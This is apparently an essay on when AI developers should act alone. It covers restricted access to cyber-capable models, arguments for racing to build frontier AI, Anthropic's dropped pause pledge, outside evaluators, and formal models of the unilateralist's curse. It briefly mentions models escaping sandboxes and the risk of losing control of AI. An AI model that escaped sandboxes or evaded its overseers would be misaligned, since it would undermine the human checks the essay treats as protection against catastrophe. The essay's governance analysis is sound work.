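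OpenAI put stricter limits on GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. The general-use version can help with defensive tasks, but OpenAI made some of the model's cyber capabilities less available than others, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced a specialized successor to its earlier cyber models, available at first only to some Daybreak Red customers (*GPT‑6 Cyber*).

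In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 serious flaws in the core of a popular operating system. OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 948 possible flaws in the core of Linux and 81 in Firefox. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each possible flaw.

Accounts differ on how many of these flaws defenders have fixed. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes the Linux findings as potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a report by CyberScoop, describes all of the Linux and Firefox flaws as already patched. No independent count like VulnCheck's is available to settle the disagreement. If OpenAI delivered a working patch with each report, it removed much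 of the burden that slowed Glasswing, though the maintainers still had to review the patches.

A smaller project provides better outside evidence. The European Union's cybersecurity agency and its emergency response team used several AI models, including some from Daybreak, to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The contrast with curl's experience suggests that the quality of reports depends heavily on how carefully people check them first.

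Daybreak is open to more people than Glasswing, but still only to thousands. They include security staff at NATO and government agencies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for organizations that provide essential services, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The subsidized access lasts six months, and eligible organizations include state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. In the table, six months is enough for organizations that can act within a few weeks, but a small water company with no security engineer would need more help than a subscription provides.

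Vetting is difficult at this scale. The engineer Max Justicz told Fernholz that he had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's license. Within two hours he had found a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, which its maintainers later fixed. Stricter checks might have kept him out. He also complained that OpenAI had since made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws. Such restrictions make misuse harder, but they also lead some defenders to use models that anyone can download.

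### How soon attackers get a substitute

Those downloadable models are now close to the restricted ones. Commey reports a July 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025.

The testing company Vals had AI models try to break into simulated company networks. The best restricted OpenAI model tested achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73%, according to Mediafax. In the harder of two scenarios, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

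Another test found no gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment in which models searched specially built web applications for planted flaws. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, more than any of five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The Israeli security company that ran the test did not include Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, so the result is little evidence of how the best restricted models would compare.

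These tests measure skill in artificial settings. A particular group of attackers may also need more or less time than the four-month lag between two models, because it may be slow to adopt a new model or may steal access to a better one. But given these results, Commey's baseline, in which sophisticated attackers wait 13 months on average, looks too slow for capabilities like those of Mythos Preview. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 ten weeks later.

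Once such a model is public, restricting an older one with similar skills does little to delay attackers, or those defenders who can run the public model themselves. Many small organizations can't run it. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, whose developer recommends at least 64 specialized chips. Cheap hosted access and help with patching are more useful to these organizations than the model's weights.

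Newer models open new gaps in capability. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and said it was better at discovering flaws. A developer therefore has to decide about each generation separately, and may be right to publish last year's capability while holding back this year's.

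### Should protective technology come first?

A defender-first window gives defenders a technology before attackers get it. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors make a broader proposal about which technologies people develop first. They argue that governments and funders should try to delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies can make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against it or replace it with something less harmful. The order matters because a vaccine, for example, does more good before an outbreak than after it.

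In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for accelerating technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, including cybersecurity. He also prefers defenses that people can use without handing power to a central authority. Glasswing and Daybreak fit his case for defensive technology better than his preference for decentralization, because in each program one company decides who qualifies as a defender.

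The proposal suits an actor who has to decide alone, because one actor's best effort is often enough to produce protective technology, while slowing a dangerous technology usually requires everyone's restraint.

The main difficulty is that the same skill at finding flaws serves both attack and defense, so a developer that speeds up one speeds up the other unless it can keep the two uses apart. Attackers also need less success than defenders. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, any one of which is enough for an attack, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each one. If defenders fix 90 flaws, the attacker still has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 20%, so most of the protection comes from the last ten repairs.

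This example is too pessimistic if both sides use similar models, because defenders then tend to fix the flaws the attacker would have found, and the remaining ones are hard for everybody to find. The repeated discoveries that the OpenSSH developers describe suggest that this overlap occurs. It makes leaving a known flaw unfixed more dangerous, but it also makes each repair more valuable. Defenders have another advantage because they can search a program before they release it, so future software may contain fewer flaws from the start.

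The public test of this idea was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, concluded in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. The average task cost about $152.

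DARPA had the finalists make their systems open source, so attackers could use them, but so could the maintainers whom Glasswing and Daybreak left out. The planted flaws made success easy to score, and they may have been easier to find than flaws in ordinary software. The systems also relied on language models from AI companies, so defenders who download a system still need access to a capable model. But DARPA rewarded patches as well as discoveries, and Glasswing lacked patches.

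The protective-technology argument is therefore stronger for security work that mainly helps defenders. A better flaw finder helps both sides, but a system that tests patches or rewrites old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors is much less useful to an attacker. Requiring a second proof of identity at login also protects people from flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic recommends several such measures because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time.

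Releasing patches quickly is also risky, since a hasty patch can break the program it protects. Help Net Security reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. An organization facing an immediate threat may reasonably accept that risk, while a hospital might prefer to wait for the review.

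A developer whose model is very good at finding software flaws can give vetted defenders access, or pay people to write and check patches, without its rivals' agreement. Publishing the weights is a different decision, because it also equips opportunistic attackers and can't be reversed. The case for publishing becomes much stronger once a comparable model is public, or once most of the exposed organizations have installed their fixes. The developer should therefore record how quickly recipients install fixes and which organizations still lack help. If few flaws get fixed, it should spend more on patching before it extends the defenders' head start, since more time is of little use to defenders who can't act on what they already know.

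## Does the argument justify building frontier AI before less careful rivals do?

A developer that has built a dangerous model can still choose who gets it. Some people argue that a careful developer should also build the most capable models, because less careful developers will otherwise lead the field. On this view, a careful leader would be a benefit that nobody else supplies, like a safety tool that no rival would pay for.

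In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about countries. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). A country that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on alignment and still finish first. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might never lose power.

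The argument is most persuasive if a rival will build the system whatever the careful developer does. Suppose the careful developer has a 20% chance of losing control of it and the rival has a 30% chance. If one of them is certain to deploy it, everybody is safer with the careful developer doing so, even though a 20% chance of catastrophe is appalling.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer keep up their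 safety work. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it aims to follow them if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

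Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement. For example, RAND, an American research organization, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

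These reasons support different conclusions. Unclear tests are a reason to rewrite the thresholds. If a necessary safeguard is impossible, the old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop, which is the purpose of a pledge to pause. Only the claim about rivals explains why stopping might be worse than continuing without the safeguard.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". But Anthropic kept some unconditional commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company will maintain at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do.

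If every developer pledges to pause only when all the others do, any one of them can block a worthwhile pause, even if they all keep their word.

Anthropic's argument against stopping alone does not by itself justify trying to be first. A company needs access to capable models to continue its safety research, but it could have that access while staying slightly behind the leader. To justify pushing ahead, it has to show that being first would make a catastrophe less likely.

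### When going first lowers the risk

In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, an action has the same value whoever takes it. The argument for racing assumes instead that one developer is safer than another, so a developer who relies on it has to compare itself with the rival that would otherwise be first.

Let r be the chance that the careful developer causes a catastrophe if it deploys, R the same chance for the rival, and w the chance that the rival deploys if the careful developer waits. Going first leads to a catastrophe with probability r, and waiting does so with probability wR. Going first is therefore safer only if

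w > r / R.

If a developer's system carries a 20% risk and its rival's carries a 30% risk, going first is less risky than waiting only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to deploy. If the rival is 50% likely to deploy, waiting carries a 15% risk and going first a 20% risk. If the developer's own risk were 5%, the rival would need to be only about 17% likely to deploy. A developer that is slightly safer than its rival must therefore be fairly sure the rival will deploy, while a much safer one can be less sure.

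The formula assumes that the first system stops the rival from deploying its own. If the rival deploys anyway, the world faces both risks, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%, compared with 30% if the careful developer had stayed out. The careful developer's system might help people defend themselves against the rival's, but the argument then depends on that defense, not only on deploying first.

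Deploying first may also mean spending less time on safety research. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the chance of catastrophe falls with the time τ spent on this research, as e^(−λτ), where λ measures how quickly the research makes progress. Suppose a careful developer makes progress 25% faster than its rival, and the rival would deploy after 30 months. If the careful developer deploys before month 24 to be first, its chance of causing a catastrophe is higher than the rival's would have been at month 30.

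A careful developer's presence in the race may make other developers hurry too. In the table, a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first, and a less careful one has a 20% chance. All developers in the race are equally likely to be first, and only the first system matters. The last column shows the percentage by which the extra competition would have to raise every developer's risk to cancel the benefit of one careful developer taking part.

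| Developers in the race | Risk if one careful developer stays | Risk if it leaves | Increase that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful, one less careful | 15% | 20% | 33% |
| One careful, four less careful | 18% | 20% | 11% |
| Two careful, three less careful | 16% | 17.5% | 9% |

One more careful developer makes less difference in a crowded field, especially if another careful developer is already there. It probably also adds less pressure to a crowded race than to a race between two, so making less difference doesn't by itself mean that it should leave. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This suggests that beating one careless rival would not remove the danger from the others, although we can't tell from the count how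 many could compete with the leaders.

The calculation also depends on developers judging their own safety correctly. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' pace by claiming to be safer than some alternative. These claims don't strictly contradict one another, since Sam Altman was mainly comparing OpenAI with authoritarian governments. But a founder who started a company because others seemed careless is unlikely to judge neutrally which one is safest.

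Suppose five developers each have a 15% risk, but each believes that its own risk is 10% and everyone else's is 20%. Each concludes that its presence lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18%, when its presence actually makes no difference. If competition makes any of them less careful, each is making the world more dangerous while believing the opposite. These errors don't average out as they do in the 2016 model, because they all favor the developer making the judgment. If the five voted on whether each developer should continue, every developer would lose by four votes to one. The vote would be poor evidence about any particular developer, because its rivals also have commercial reasons to vote against it, but it would reveal a disagreement that developers can't see from their own private calculations.

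### Why fear of catastrophe can speed up a race

Tan's paper, which first appeared in December 2025, explains how worry about catastrophe can encourage racing. Two sides compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains V. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the leader can expect

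πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe costs both sides the same amount, so D drops out when a side compares leading with following. It prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π. But leading is worth more than nothing only when V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Between these values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each side deploys although it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

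Suppose the cost is 1 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm to each side, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.75. If it would do 100, the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25. A worse catastrophe doesn't make either side wait longer, but it makes the race much more harmful.

The effect is stronger if a side thinks it is safer than its rival. Let its own chance of building a safe system be π_s and its rival's be π_r. Going first then has an additional benefit of

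D(π_s − π_r),

which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With chances of 80% and 70% and a loss of 10, the premium is 1. This equals the whole cost of deployment, so the side would deploy even a system with no economic value. With a loss of 100, the premium is 10. The people who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rival's safeguards therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan adds that a smaller disaster could speed up the race, because it might convince both sides that D is larger than they had thought.

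Tan's model differs from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan describes it as a formal version of the curse. In the model, both sides may agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be, and any mistake is about whose safeguards are better. If a side is right that it is safer and that its rival is about to deploy, going first reduces the danger. The model explains why sincere people might race, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong to do so.

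The result depends heavily on treating the rival's deployment as certain. A side that waits in Tan's model doesn't prevent a catastrophe, because its rival deploys a system that is just as risky. If both sides are equally safe and the rival would deploy only with probability w, a side prefers to deploy when V is greater than

[I + (1 − w)(1 − π)D] / π.

With a loss of 100, this threshold is 1.25 if the rival is certain to deploy, 3.75 if it is 90% likely to, and 13.75 if it is 50% likely to. Even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back triples the value at which racing becomes attractive, because the size of the catastrophe matters again once waiting might prevent it.

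The winner-takes-all assumption also matters. Tan calculates what share of the prize the follower would have to receive for both sides to wait as long as is jointly best. In the example, this share is 40% if each side would lose 10 in a catastrophe and 49% if each would lose 100. Before anyone knows who will win, a leader could promise to share its gains. This would give its rivals less reason to hurry, provided they believed the promise.

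### When restraint serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause for maximum safety. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but winning this way carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, whereas winning after a pause carries none. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, so C = 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

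Let q be the chance that the rival wins if both make the same choice, W the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, and s the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. B measures how much racing helps. If its rival pauses, a state should also pause when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

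The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race with B equal to 1.5, one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Outcome | Evenly matched states | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the other state races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
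| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched states that both put C at 5 can therefore end up racing when neither wants to, because each fears that the other won't pause. A large lead makes a mutual pause easier, which partly supports Aschenbrenner. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to pause, and a state that starts even and tries to gain a lead has to race when the danger is greatest. The thresholds also fall if losing is less disastrous. With a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1, evenly matched states both pause once C is above 5.9.

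Roussel and colleagues get a different result from Tan because in their model a state's own restraint changes the chance of catastrophe. Neither model establishes which situation the United States and China are in. A state that "pauses" in Roussel and colleagues' model can still build superintelligence first, and if it does, the system is perfectly safe. Their pause is therefore more like slower development with every precaution than a ban, which would require states to give up more. The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of experts, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

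Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite statements by leading researchers, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But most of the government action they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic's account of politics in early 2026 suggests that governments have since moved in the other direction.

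Rendall and colleagues dispute that China is certain to race. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. American policy hasn't been consistent, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If China isn't racing, an American race might provoke it to start, creating the competitor that was supposed to justify the race. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

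Public behavior is limited evidence, because a government could hide such a program. Z.ai's rapid progress also shows that a Chinese company can stay close to the leaders without any declared national race. But justifying a race to protect the world from a rival requires evidence that the rival would deploy a dangerous system even if nobody were about to beat it, not just evidence that it can compete.

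Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might attack before the United States could use its lead, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment, so it might not use the lead to improve safety. This last objection is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument, which treats a lead as valuable because the leader can slow down without falling behind.

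### Can a leader prove that it will hold back?

Rivals would have less reason to race if they trusted the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about the use of an advantage, not a pause in development, but a developer that promises to spend its lead on safety would also need to convince its rivals.

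Spending money on reassurance proves little about a country's intentions, because a country that secretly planned to dominate the others would spend it too. It would gain even more than a peaceful country from preventing an attack while it built up its power. A public promise is more informative if breaking it would harm the country that made it. But a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and a later government might not share the intentions of the one that made the promise.

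Anthropic's pledge to pause shows that intentions can change. The company made it in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, before reaching the higher capability levels at which it expected the required safeguards to be hardest to provide. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. Even so, a rival that had counted on the pledge lasting until the end of the race would have been mistaken.

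Patell and Guest think material penalties are more promising. A country could place assets in escrow with an outside party and lose them if it broke its commitment. The penalty would have to exceed the gain from breaking the commitment, which may be impossible if that gain is control over everyone else. The country could instead limit what its AI systems are able or willing to do. Others would then have to verify that the known systems have those limits and that no secret systems exist.

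The United States may not need to prove conclusively that it would not destroy a rival. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that AI could give anyone overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get that power, and a 30% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined chance is 6%. Reassurance that halves the last figure reduces the combined chance to 3%, which might be enough to prevent a desperate response. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is more feasible when rivals are uncertain than when they are sure that one country is about to dominate them.

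### Letting outside evaluators in

Some unilateral commitments don't depend on building frontier AI first. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and support global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. The other two proposals require other participants.

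Letting in outside evaluators meets several of the criteria that racing fails. It is useful even if no rival does the same, it gives nobody a reason to deploy sooner, and the company can correct the arrangement if it works badly. It is also less risky for a careful company than for a careless one, which has more to fear from what the evaluators might find. Willingness to let them in is therefore better evidence of care than spending money, which both kinds of company can do equally well.

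Outsiders learn more from an evaluation if the evaluator can publish unfavorable results. Suppose an evaluator would give a careful company a clean report 90% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. An outsider who initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either should be 69% confident that it is careful after one clean report. If the company can suppress unfavorable reports, both kinds of company will appear to have a clean record, and the outsider should stay at 50%.

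Anthropic had already given outsiders some role. In version 3.0 of its policy, it committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months and to having them reviewed externally under certain conditions, which its models did not yet meet in February. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, but a review of a finished report can miss problems that an employee would notice.

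Evaluators without the authority to stop a release can only warn people. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei had called in June for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. A law requiring this would also cover developers that would never volunteer for testing, which are the developers that the argument for racing is about.

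Greater openness carries a risk. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while every rival is far from finishing, because rivals who can see each other's progress don't need to hurry. But if monitoring reveals that one side is about to deploy, a side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. Evaluators can reduce this danger by publishing what they learn about a company's safeguards and keeping its release schedule confidential. They would still need a way to alert a government if the company was about to deploy a system they considered unsafe.

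## How can a developer check its own case for acting alone?

Outside evaluators can examine a developer's safeguards, but the developer still has to decide which steps to take without its rivals' agreement. The strongest objection to acting alone is that AI may be the field where the unilateralist's curse does the most damage. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts Bostrom and colleagues' reasoning but thinks society usually catches the mistakes that result. He makes exceptions for tail risks (small chances of extremely bad outcomes), weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI falls under all three.

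In Armstrong's reassuring cases, somebody can stop a mistake later. A researcher searching for malaria drugs by computer may find a promising molecule that the same program flags for possible side effects. Competitors may have passed it over, but she should still send it on, because later drug tests are meant to catch such problems. A small company has less reason to worry about the unilateralist's curse than a large one, since regulators can more easily withdraw a product that few people depend on.

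Leaded gasoline had no such safeguard, because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution. Tail risks are even harder to assess. There is little data about them, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. In surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Wider disagreement makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If errors are twice as large as in the 2016 model, the chance that at least one of five actors takes a step worth −1 rises from 57.8% to 84.2%.

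Armstrong exempted the AI of 2016 from his objection, but AI agents that can break into a company's systems are much closer to what he feared. His objection applies to some steps more than others, because it depends on whether anyone can catch a mistake afterward. It mostly doesn't apply to releasing a testing program like Inspect, which organizations can stop using, or a patch, which maintainers can review before they install it. A developer can't withdraw a published alignment method, though a single paper seldom carries much tail risk. The objection applies fully to publishing the weights of a model that is very good at attacking software, and to racing to build a more capable one.

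Even in these cases, Armstrong writes that a company shouldn't rely on its own "naïve initial judgement", not that it must hold back. This leaves open how the company should test that judgment.

### Questions to ask before acting

Suppose a developer has analyzed a step and come out in favor. Good and harmful steps are equally common, and analyses like this one are right 75% of the time. The step would do 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. Acting at once is then worth

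0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5

on average. The developer can test this figure with seven questions.

*Who else could act?* If nobody else could, the unilateralist's curse doesn't arise, and the developer faces only the ordinary risk of being wrong. Asking this helps a developer notice when it is treating its own judgment as typical, though that judgment may be the most optimistic of many.

A developer can check whether its rivals have already considered the step. If four equally reliable rivals have examined it and would have acted on a favorable signal, their inaction lowers the chance that the step is good to 3.6%, as in the earlier example of the five researchers. Acting is then worth about −19. If the rivals have never thought about the step, the value of acting remains 2.5. The developer can sometimes find out which is true by looking for published discussions or asking a former employee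 of a rival.

*What would rivals give up by acting?* A large sacrifice can explain their silence, but it has to explain nearly all of it for acting alone to be worthwhile. If only one in ten rivals with a favorable signal would have made the sacrifice, acting is still worth about 1.3. If one in four would have, it is worth −1.1. Asking this also helps a developer avoid the opposite mistake of dropping a good step because it reads its rivals' unwillingness to make the sacrifice as disapproval.

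*Can the developer undo the step?* If it could reverse three quarters of the harm, acting would be worth 6.25 instead of 2.5. It should check that others would let it reverse the step, since Bostrom and colleagues warn that actors who disagree may waste resources undoing each other's work.

*How bad is the worst outcome?* The calculation has only two outcomes, but a step that usually does 20 units of harm may occasionally do far more. A 1-in-400 chance of losing an additional 1,000 would cancel the expected gain of 2.5. A developer can't estimate such a chance precisely, but it should at least describe how the disaster would happen and ask someone who fears it whether the description is fair.

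*Does the developer profit?* Commercial interest can make an analysis less reliable even if nobody lies. Suppose analysts who want to release a product would judge 90% of good steps favorably, but also half of the harmful ones. A favorable result is then right only 64% of the time, and acting on it is worth −0.7. The developer may not notice its own bias, so someone who gains nothing from the release should repeat the analysis.

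*Would a smaller or reversible first step yield the same information?* Suppose a trial would do a tenth of the harm and reveal whether the full step is good. The developer could then take the full step only if it was good, and the average value would rise to 7. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a trial of this kind. But a small trial can miss rare failures, just as a small set of test scenarios can. A trial also isn't small if it gives away the whole secret, as a limited release of a model's weights might.

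### What asking first is worth

The developer could also ask four peers who are as reliable as it is and who judge the step independently. Before asking, it is 75% confident that the step is good. If it is right, at least two of the four will agree with it 94.9% of the time. If it is wrong, at least two will share the mistake 26.2% of the time. A developer that acts only if at least two peers agree can therefore expect

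0.75 × 0.949 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.262 × 20 = 5.8.

Asking is worth about 3.3 more than acting at once, so it is better to ask unless the loss from delay is greater than that. The loss may instead grow with the value of the step, because a good step often does less good when it comes late. In that case, asking is better until the delay removes about half of the possible gain of 10, provided the developer requires more agreement as the gain shrinks. A week of consultation is therefore usually worthwhile for an AI model that took months to train, but it may not be for a virus genome while infections are doubling every four days.

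At these stakes, the developer should act if at least two of the four answers are favorable. Two favorable answers and the developer's own favorable signal make three against two, so the step is still 75% likely to be good. With only one favorable answer, the chance falls to 25%. If the developer waits for all four to agree, as strict deference requires, the average value drops to 2.4, slightly less than that of acting without asking anyone, so consultation helps here only if the developer is willing to overrule some of the people it consults.

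The developer doesn't need a large panel either. Asking one peer, and acting only if that peer agrees, yields a gain of 4.4, more than half the gain from asking four.

Consulting peers matters much less when a step is reversible. If the developer could undo three quarters of the harm, consulting four peers would add only about 0.5, because acting at once would already be fairly safe. A developer with limited time for consultation should use it on steps it can't undo.

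### When peers share the same errors

These calculations assume that the peers' errors are independent. The table shows how much of the gain remains when they aren't. In each row, the developer uses the rule that works best for that case.

| How the four peers form their views | Average value of asking first | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| All four rely on one source, independent of the developer | 4.4 | 1.9 |
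| Each has a 50% chance of copying the developer's view | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| All four rely on the developer's own analysis | 2.5 | 0 |

Four peers who repeat one expert's opinion provide no more evidence than that expert alone. If each peer may be copying the developer, their agreement is weaker evidence, but disagreement is unusually informative. In that case, the developer should require three favorable answers instead of two. If it still accepts two, the gain shrinks to 0.7.

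A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives an extreme example in which 90% of a population takes its opinion from the same guru. An action he approves of appears to have broad support, while one he opposes appears unilateral even if the other 10% follow many different teachers and all think he is wrong. The commenter contrasts this with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's method of looking for forecasters who don't usually agree and becoming more confident when they do. For the developer, four independent favorable answers would raise the chance that the step is good from 75% to 99.6%, but four copies of its own opinion would leave it at 75%.

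The commenter's advice is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People should form their own views and be free to argue that the group is wrong, but base important actions on the group's combined judgment. A group that discourages dissent destroys the independence that makes its agreement informative. A developer can ask each peer for a written judgment before revealing its own view or letting the peers talk to one another. The developer and its peers can then compare their reasons.

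The developer should also choose peers who won't profit from the step. Boston College's *pairs in decision making* describes an experiment in which 54% of participants deciding alone cheated to get more raffle tickets, compared with 73% of those deciding with a partner. Cheating in a raffle is very different from releasing an AI system, but the result is a reason not to count a colleague with the same stock options as an independent check.

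### When asking is impossible or dangerous

A developer that doesn't know who else could act, or has no time to find out, has to allow for the curse on its own. Suppose all five actors face the stakes above and can't communicate. If each follows its own signal, the group loses 2.6 on average, because one of them so often takes a harmful step. If they reason about when their choice matters, as in the earlier example of the five researchers, each should act on a favorable signal only about 18% of the time. The group then gains 0.5 on average, compared with 3.4 if the five could vote by majority.

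Asking others can also reveal the hazard. If the step is to publish a dangerous finding, anyone who hears about it might leak or publish it. But suppose a leak would do the same good or harm as publication. A developer with a favorable signal should then ask, however likely a leak is, because it would otherwise publish at once and so loses nothing if the finding leaks.

A developer with an unfavorable signal thinks the finding is 75% likely to be harmful, so publishing would be worth −12.5 on average, while staying silent would be worth 0. Asking four peers might reveal that it was too pessimistic, and that possibility is worth about 1.1 if nobody leaks. Asking is worthwhile only if the total chance of a leak is below about 8%, or 2% per peer. A developer that leans toward disclosure should almost always consult somebody first, but one that leans against it should usually keep the finding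 to itself.

The developer can make consulting others less dangerous by revealing less. It can ask how they would treat a general type of finding, without giving the method, or ask one trusted expert instead of several. Answers to a general question are less reliable, since the peers can't examine the evidence. If the developer can't safely describe even the general type, that suggests the step is hard to undo and the worst outcome may be very bad.

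### How well do people make these corrections?

Experiments suggest that people correct for the curse, but not enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight main experiments with 1,518 people. Its participants included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, as well as members of the public. Some considered scenarios and others played games for money, in which everyone who could bring about an event shared the same goal but had different information. People usually acted too often, going ahead when their own information made the event seem only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more.

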